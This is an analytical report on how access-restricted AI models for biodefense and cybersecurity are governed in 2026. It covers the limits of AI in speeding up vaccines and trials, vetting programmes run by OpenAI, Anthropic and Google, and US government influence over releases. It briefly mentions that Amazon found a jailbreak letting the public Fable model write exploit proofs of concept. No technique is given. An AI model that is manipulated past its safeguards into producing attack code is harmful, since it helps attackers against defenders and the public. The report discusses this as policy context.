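This slightly understates how much AI could help, because the design was quick only after years of research on related coronaviruses and on mRNA, the genetic molecule in the vaccine. With a less familiar virus, scientists might need years to find a part of it that a vaccine can target, and a model such as GPT-Rosalind could save much more time. It might also help scientists choose better candidates, so that fewer fail in expensive trials.

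The large trial is much harder to shorten. Moderna's volunteers received two doses 28 days apart. Researchers then waited for some of them to catch the virus in ordinary life, so they could compare infections in the vaccine and placebo groups. US regulators also wanted at least two months of safety data after the final dose for half of the participants. The gap between doses and the safety period add up to about 88 days, which faster laboratory work cannot reduce.

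A trial also needs an outbreak that is still spreading. In September 2022 Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, which causes a form of Ebola disease and had no licensed vaccine. Trial doses arrived remarkably fast, in 79 days, but the last known patient had already left hospital, so researchers couldn't test whether the vaccines worked. When the virus returned in January 2025, a trial began within four days because Uganda already had doses and a prepared team, not because scientists had designed a vaccine any faster.

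Even after a vaccine is approved, it can take a long time to reach people. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid vaccines, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Manufacturing, purchasing and delivery caused most of that delay, and a better model of the virus would have done little to shorten it.

### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI, the vaccine funder that received access to GPT-Rosalind in May, proposed its 100 Days Mission in 2021. It aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. That is less than a third as long as the fastest recent effort, the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine, which Britain authorised 326 days after the virus's genome became public. Mass production would start around day 100, and most people would get their dose considerably later.

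The two waiting periods in Moderna's Covid trial would use up almost all of the 100 days, so repeating the Covid trials faster would not meet that target. CEPI therefore wants to do as much of the work as possible before an outbreak. Scientists would develop prototype vaccines for the most dangerous virus families and adapt one when a new virus from that family appears. Trial sites and factories would be ready in advance. Researchers would also look for signs in the blood that predict protection, so that regulators could make an initial decision without waiting for thousands of volunteers to encounter the virus.

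AI could help with much of this by comparing related viruses, suggesting which prototypes to build first, and analysing blood samples from earlier trials. But most of these jobs belong to the years between outbreaks, when there is less money and urgency. A model that becomes available during an emergency can mainly help adapt what already exists.

### Biological defences that AI can speed up directly

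Some defences against disease are much closer to software than a vaccine is, and DNA-order screening is the best example. If a developer improves how a screening system judges unfamiliar sequences, suppliers who already use the system can install the new version in days. They can also test it on stored sequences, without human volunteers.

A health agency could use AI to build several outbreak forecasts, compare them with the latest cases and update them overnight. But the forecasts' accuracy depends on the case reports, and clinics may not have tests in the first weeks of an outbreak. Officials also have to act on the forecasts.

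Tests are quick to design but depend on manufacturing. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began sending out Covid test kits in early February 2020, less than a month after the genome became public. A faulty component kept many state laboratories from getting reliable results, and the agency needed most of the month to find a way around the problem, a delay that faster design would not have shortened.

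Existing drugs are a promising middle case. In March 2020, RECOVERY, a large British trial, began testing several of them on hospital patients with Covid. By mid-June it had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors could use it immediately because factories had been making it for decades and its side effects were familiar. A model that identified the right existing drug to test might therefore save lives months sooner than one that designed a new drug.

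| Defence | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| **DNA-order screening** | Judging unfamiliar sequences | Getting suppliers to screen |
| **Outbreak modelling** | Building and updating forecasts | Collecting case data and acting on it |
| **Diagnostic tests** | Choosing what the test should detect | Making reliable kits |
| **Existing drugs** | Choosing which ones to try | Trials in patients |
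| **New vaccines and drugs** | Design and analysis | Laboratory work, trials, factories and delivery |

### No measured results from GPT-Rosalind

As of early December 2026, no GPT-Rosalind user appears to have published a measured improvement in any of these defences. When OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense in May, the participants mostly described plans, and the mouse-brain analysis in October was not about biodefense.

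In cybersecurity, by contrast, Google and Mozilla have shipped repairs for flaws that the restricted models found. Part of the reason is that a vaccine takes longer to deliver than a software repair. If scientists had finished designing a vaccine with GPT-Rosalind at the beginning of June and then matched Moderna's pace, regulators would authorise it in about May 2027. The lack of a finished vaccine is therefore almost no evidence of how well the model works. Teams could test the model's outbreak modelling much sooner by asking it to forecast past epidemics and comparing its errors with those of existing methods, provided it hadn't learned the outcomes in training.

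Even a good result of that kind would need to be compared with the general models' results. A public model might forecast just as well, because forecasting rarely involves the laboratory details that the filters block.

### What a head start is worth in biology

A few months of early access could be quite valuable for screening, because suppliers can start using an improvement almost immediately. The same few months save little time on a new vaccine unless scientists use them before an outbreak and there is enough trial and manufacturing capacity to continue the work.

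Attackers face delays too, because they need materials, equipment and skill, and their experiments can fail. But they don't need to prove that anything is safe or get a regulator's approval, and they don't need to manufacture billions of doses, because a contagious virus copies itself. If AI sped up design equally for both, the defender would still have more slow steps left. Faster research alone therefore can't make up for a late start, which is a strong reason to keep the most dangerous biological help away from attackers even when defenders have the same model.

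During the 2026 Ebola outbreak, for example, OpenAI announced CEPI's access to GPT-Rosalind 12 days after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, about an eighth of the time the 100 Days Mission allows. The model might still have helped CEPI's scientists compare vaccine candidates. It would have been more useful years earlier, when they could have taken a vaccine against the Bundibugyo strain through its first safety trials and stored doses for the next outbreak.

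## Who decides access: OpenAI, governments, rivals and critics

OpenAI decided when CEPI would get GPT-Rosalind, and it decides which companies and individuals get its cyber models. At the start of 2026, governments had hardly any formal say in such decisions. By summer, the US government was influencing which companies could use OpenAI's newest general model, and critics were questioning how much control OpenAI or the government should have.

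### Governments as customers and testers

A week after OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 people who defend federal computer systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), governments that wanted the model had to apply to OpenAI and go through the same vetting as companies. OpenAI was also starting to brief Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States.

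Governments also test the models. In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI did not say that either body had to report a favourable result before customers could get access.

In biology, OpenAI briefed the White House before it announced Rosalind Biodefense. Buntz points out that a little over a week earlier, hours before a planned signing, President Trump had postponed an executive order on reviewing the most powerful models before release. With no standard process in place, OpenAI set its own terms for early government access.

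European institutions got access because OpenAI offered it. In May the company promised GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted European businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities, and to EU bodies including the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

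### The executive order and the GPT-5.6 preview

On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which creates a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

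The government therefore gets access before both approved defenders and the public. If OpenAI used the full 30 days, a hospital or software maintainer in Daybreak could lose a month to find and fix flaws. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so GPT-Rosalind's biology skills wouldn't bring it into the process.

The order also rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. But ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models. Amazon had found a jailbreak for Fable, the public model. Axios's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with Amazon's findings, that the jailbreak let Fable write proofs of concept. These are pieces of code that demonstrate a flaw, and security teams often use them to fix it. The models returned on 1 July, according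 to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a preview for about 20 companies.

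Accounts differ on who chose the participants in the GPT-5.6 rollout. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* quoted a memo in which Altman expected approval "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had told the government who the participants were. OpenAI also objected to making the arrangement the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

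CAISI tested the models further, and OpenAI released them to the public on 9 July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said the administration had approved the release, but a White House official denied it, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official was right that the order required no permission, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best models, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

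Think tanks on the political right and left have described the result as licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, called it a de facto preapproval regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Center for American Progress, on the left, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer.

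The government finalised its voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read it while open-source developers were largely left out. In November, the administration was still refusing to disclose details, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

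The secrecy makes it hard to tell how far the government's influence extends. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described power moving from the companies to the government. That description fits the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6, a general model, but fits Daybreak less well because OpenAI publishes its own admission rules and carries out its own reviews for that program. Still, outsiders can't rule out that officials also influence which customers get a model as capable as GPT-6 Cyber.

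### Glasswing, Fairwind and Google's work in biology

Anthropic and Google also restrict their strongest cyber capabilities to approved defenders. Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April by giving about 40 organisations its Mythos model, which it was withholding from the public. It chose the participants itself, and others spent two months lobbying to join, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In June, Anthropic was still working on a formal programme and had not announced a start date.

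Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September, starting with governments, critical infrastructure and widely used technology platforms (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Participants got the specialised model Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws, then writes and checks repairs. Shao reports that by November Google was also offering vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon, one of its most capable general models, without cyber guardrails.

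| Programme | Size | How defenders get in | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Daybreak** | 2,000 organisations and workspaces by early September | Open application; individuals can apply for Blue | General models with fewer blocks, or specialised cyber models |
| **Anthropic's Glasswing** | More than 200 companies and governments by early June | Anthropic selects them | Mythos models |
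| **Google's Fairwind** | More than 650 partners in early September | Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team | Gemini models for cyber defence, with CodeMender |

Unusually, OpenAI accepts individuals and lets approved security firms use the models in work for clients. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* limits its specialised model to organisations' internal security teams and forbids those organisations to share or sell access, so Google can be more confident about who is using the model. OpenAI's approach can help a hospital that has no security team of its own, but OpenAI has to trust the security firm the hospital hires.

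The companies differ more in biology. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (July 2026) describes its programme with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs with AI. The two companies had formed more than 15 partnerships in a year with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups. Trusted researchers get Google's latest scientific systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures, and Isomorphic has a unit ready to use its own drug-design system during an outbreak.

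OpenAI relies more on outside developers, who can apply to Rosalind Biodefense with their own ideas and use a model trained to refuse less. This could produce a wider range of tools. Google keeps some of the most sensitive work with its own staff, which avoids part of the vetting problem but limits how many projects it can support.

Google is also adapting SynthID, its method for watermarking AI output, to biology. DNA suppliers could then recognise AI-designed sequences and examine them more carefully. They would still need the screening that Fourth Eon and SecureDNA are working on to check designs from tools that don't add the watermark.

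### A private company decides who may defend themselves

Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios argued in the *kingmakers* article that they now also compete on access to models, which gives OpenAI and Anthropic power over the whole industry. If OpenAI rejects a firm for Daybreak Red, the firm may lose clients to an approved competitor without learning exactly why. Even George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, has argued that AI developers alone should not decide what is safe, Quartz reported.

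OpenAI's best defence is that somebody has to decide who gets access, and the government might do it worse. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the government's restrictions on Fable and Mythos. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, arguing that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts for defensive work.

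Government selection could also become political. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly grants early access to one party's national committee before an election and denies it to the other's. The White House said in its June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that it was not in the business of "picking winners and losers", but within the month it was involved in choosing who could use GPT-5.6.

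*White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, adds that a licensing regime could protect established companies from new competitors. With private programmes, a defender whom OpenAI rejects can still try Anthropic or Google.

This is a good argument against secret government control, but a weaker argument for letting OpenAI decide access at its own discretion. OpenAI could keep running Daybreak and still let an independent panel hear appeals from rejected organisations. It could also publish how many applicants it rejects and the most common reasons.

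Biologists have also debated who should control access to longer-established tools. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) warned that without a clear account of the threats, it is uncertain which design tools need restricted access and who should manage it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, supports restrictions that depend on each tool's risk and the kind of access a user gets. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a partial alternative to company control, in which research institutions would vouch for their own scientists and share responsibility for vetting them.

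The objection is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. Almost every organisation has computers to protect, and one that is refused access is less able to defend itself against attacks that are already happening. Far fewer people need advanced help with virus experiments, and most of them already need an institution's permission to do the work.

### Small and foreign defenders

OpenAI described the banks and security firms that joined its cyber programme in April as already world-renowned for their security, so they were hardly the defenders with the greatest need. The risk to poorly funded infrastructure came up that month when OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House committee staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

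Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replied at the April event in Washington that tiered access would let more organisations use advanced AI, including local water utilities. OpenAI has since supported this with subsidies and through security firms that can serve clients without their own access. The June executive order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. For small American defenders, this is a fairly convincing answer, provided the help reaches them.

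It is less convincing for defenders abroad. OpenAI has made agreements with many governments, and Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports one with Poland. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue* names Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA among the companies that already had GPT-5.5. But the Foundation for American Innovation noted that the GPT-5.6 preview went only to US companies, and the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic specifically targeted foreigners.

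A European electricity company could therefore pass all of OpenAI's checks and still lose its access because of a decision in Washington. OpenAI can't prevent this with better vetting. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, treats the order as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning how far a country can control the AI it depends on. A foreign defender would be wise to keep a second tool, perhaps an open-weight model, that it can run without permission from the United States.

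Small teams are worse off in biology, where OpenAI requires an institution with insider-risk controls. The requirement is hardest on small laboratories in poorer countries, which may be the first to see a new virus. Rosalind Biodefense pays for the model but not for setting up the controls.

NTI, which interviewed more than 20 experts, treats fair access as one of its two main principles and suggests that access through an API, with proper oversight, could widen use. Laboratories would then not need their own powerful computers, but they would still need somebody to vouch for them. A regional health body or an organisation such as CEPI might be able to vouch for several at once.

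### Open-weight models

Vetting defenders may achieve very little if attackers can soon download a model that does the same work. Stamos told Axios that open Chinese models were not far behind Fable 5 in analysing security flaws (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). According to the open letter, the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could reproduce the ability that had alarmed the White House. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that the government's own vetting plan would exempt these lower-cost models.

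OpenAI accepts much of this, which is partly why it wants to equip defenders first. On this view, the restriction is worthwhile even if it delays attackers by only a few months, as long as defenders use that time to repair software.

Fable could write a proof of concept for a flaw, but Stamos said that only Anthropic's restricted Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. This distinction helps OpenAI because it means the open models were catching up with what a public model could do, while the most dangerous abilities were still scarce in June.

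This supports keeping models like GPT-6 Cyber restricted but weakens the case for strict public filters on more ordinary security work. Once anyone can download a model that writes a useful proof of concept, blocking the same help in ChatGPT mostly inconveniences defenders. OpenAI should regularly compare its public filters with what the best open-weight models can do, and relax them where they no longer delay anyone.

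The case for delay is stronger in biology, where attackers need more than a computer and defences take longer to deploy. But the barriers to an attack are falling. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, warn that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are spreading abilities that only state programmes once had. As well as prevention, they argue for better detection and response, which would still help after a dangerous model became public.

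### Restriction as a sales strategy

Axios wrote in June that selective access gives OpenAI and Anthropic "the best of both worlds", because they can keep dangerous hacking abilities away from most people and still earn money from them. A restricted model may also look more impressive because many companies want it and can't have it.

Altman has made a similar accusation against Anthropic, dismissing its restricted release of Mythos as "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site. Days later, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. The two programmes differed in that OpenAI already gave a wider group of defenders a less permissive version, but Altman's criticism applies at least partly to OpenAI's top tier.

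The main reply is that restriction also costs OpenAI money, since it could sell GPT-6 Cyber to many more customers if it stopped vetting them. When the government limited GPT-5.6, OpenAI pushed for a broad release, which it would have had less reason to do if it profited mainly from scarcity. A safeguard can also work even if the company that runs it makes a profit.

A conflict of interest remains, because the people who approve customers work for a company that wants more of them. OpenAI could admit a large customer with poor security for the money that customer might bring in. OpenAI's rule that no purchase guarantees access is meant to prevent this, but outsiders can't check how well it works. An auditor could compare approval rates for big spenders with those for nonprofits that have similar safeguards.

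This objection is also stronger in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had released four specialised models by November and competes with Anthropic and Google for the same customers. Drug companies pay for GPT-Rosalind, but OpenAI gives developers in Rosalind Biodefense free access and probably earns little from them directly.

### What the law covers

As of early December 2026, no US law appears to set rules for whom OpenAI may approve or give rejected applicants a specific right to appeal. State laws such as California's SB 53 require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but let them choose their own customers. Ordinary computer-crime law applies once somebody misuses a model. The June order directed the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers.

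The government's legal power over access is also uncertain. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not have created mandatory licensing without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls those rules a strained fit. They restrict the release of controlled technology to foreigners, and the department has previously said that potential access to answers a model hasn't yet written does not count as a release. In May 2025 the administration had already rescinded the rule that would have placed model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in a specific export category.

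For now the United States relies mostly on companies' promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI and five other companies signed a commitment in late September to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The deadline for hiring the auditors is 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). If the scope of the audits allows, the auditors could usefully examine how OpenAI vets its users.

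Congress is considering stronger rules. The Center for American Progress wants any government restriction on a model to come with public disclosure and a right to go to court. It names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at some of this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes how the revised Frontier Act and two other major proposals would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. They deal mainly with whether a company may release a model, not with which defenders should get access to a model the company restricts.

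The EU has gone further in giving a regulator access. Its AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers since August. Officials can therefore test a model such as Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber even if its developer doesn't want to share it. The act doesn't entitle a European hospital to use the model for its own defence, so the hospital still has to apply to the company.
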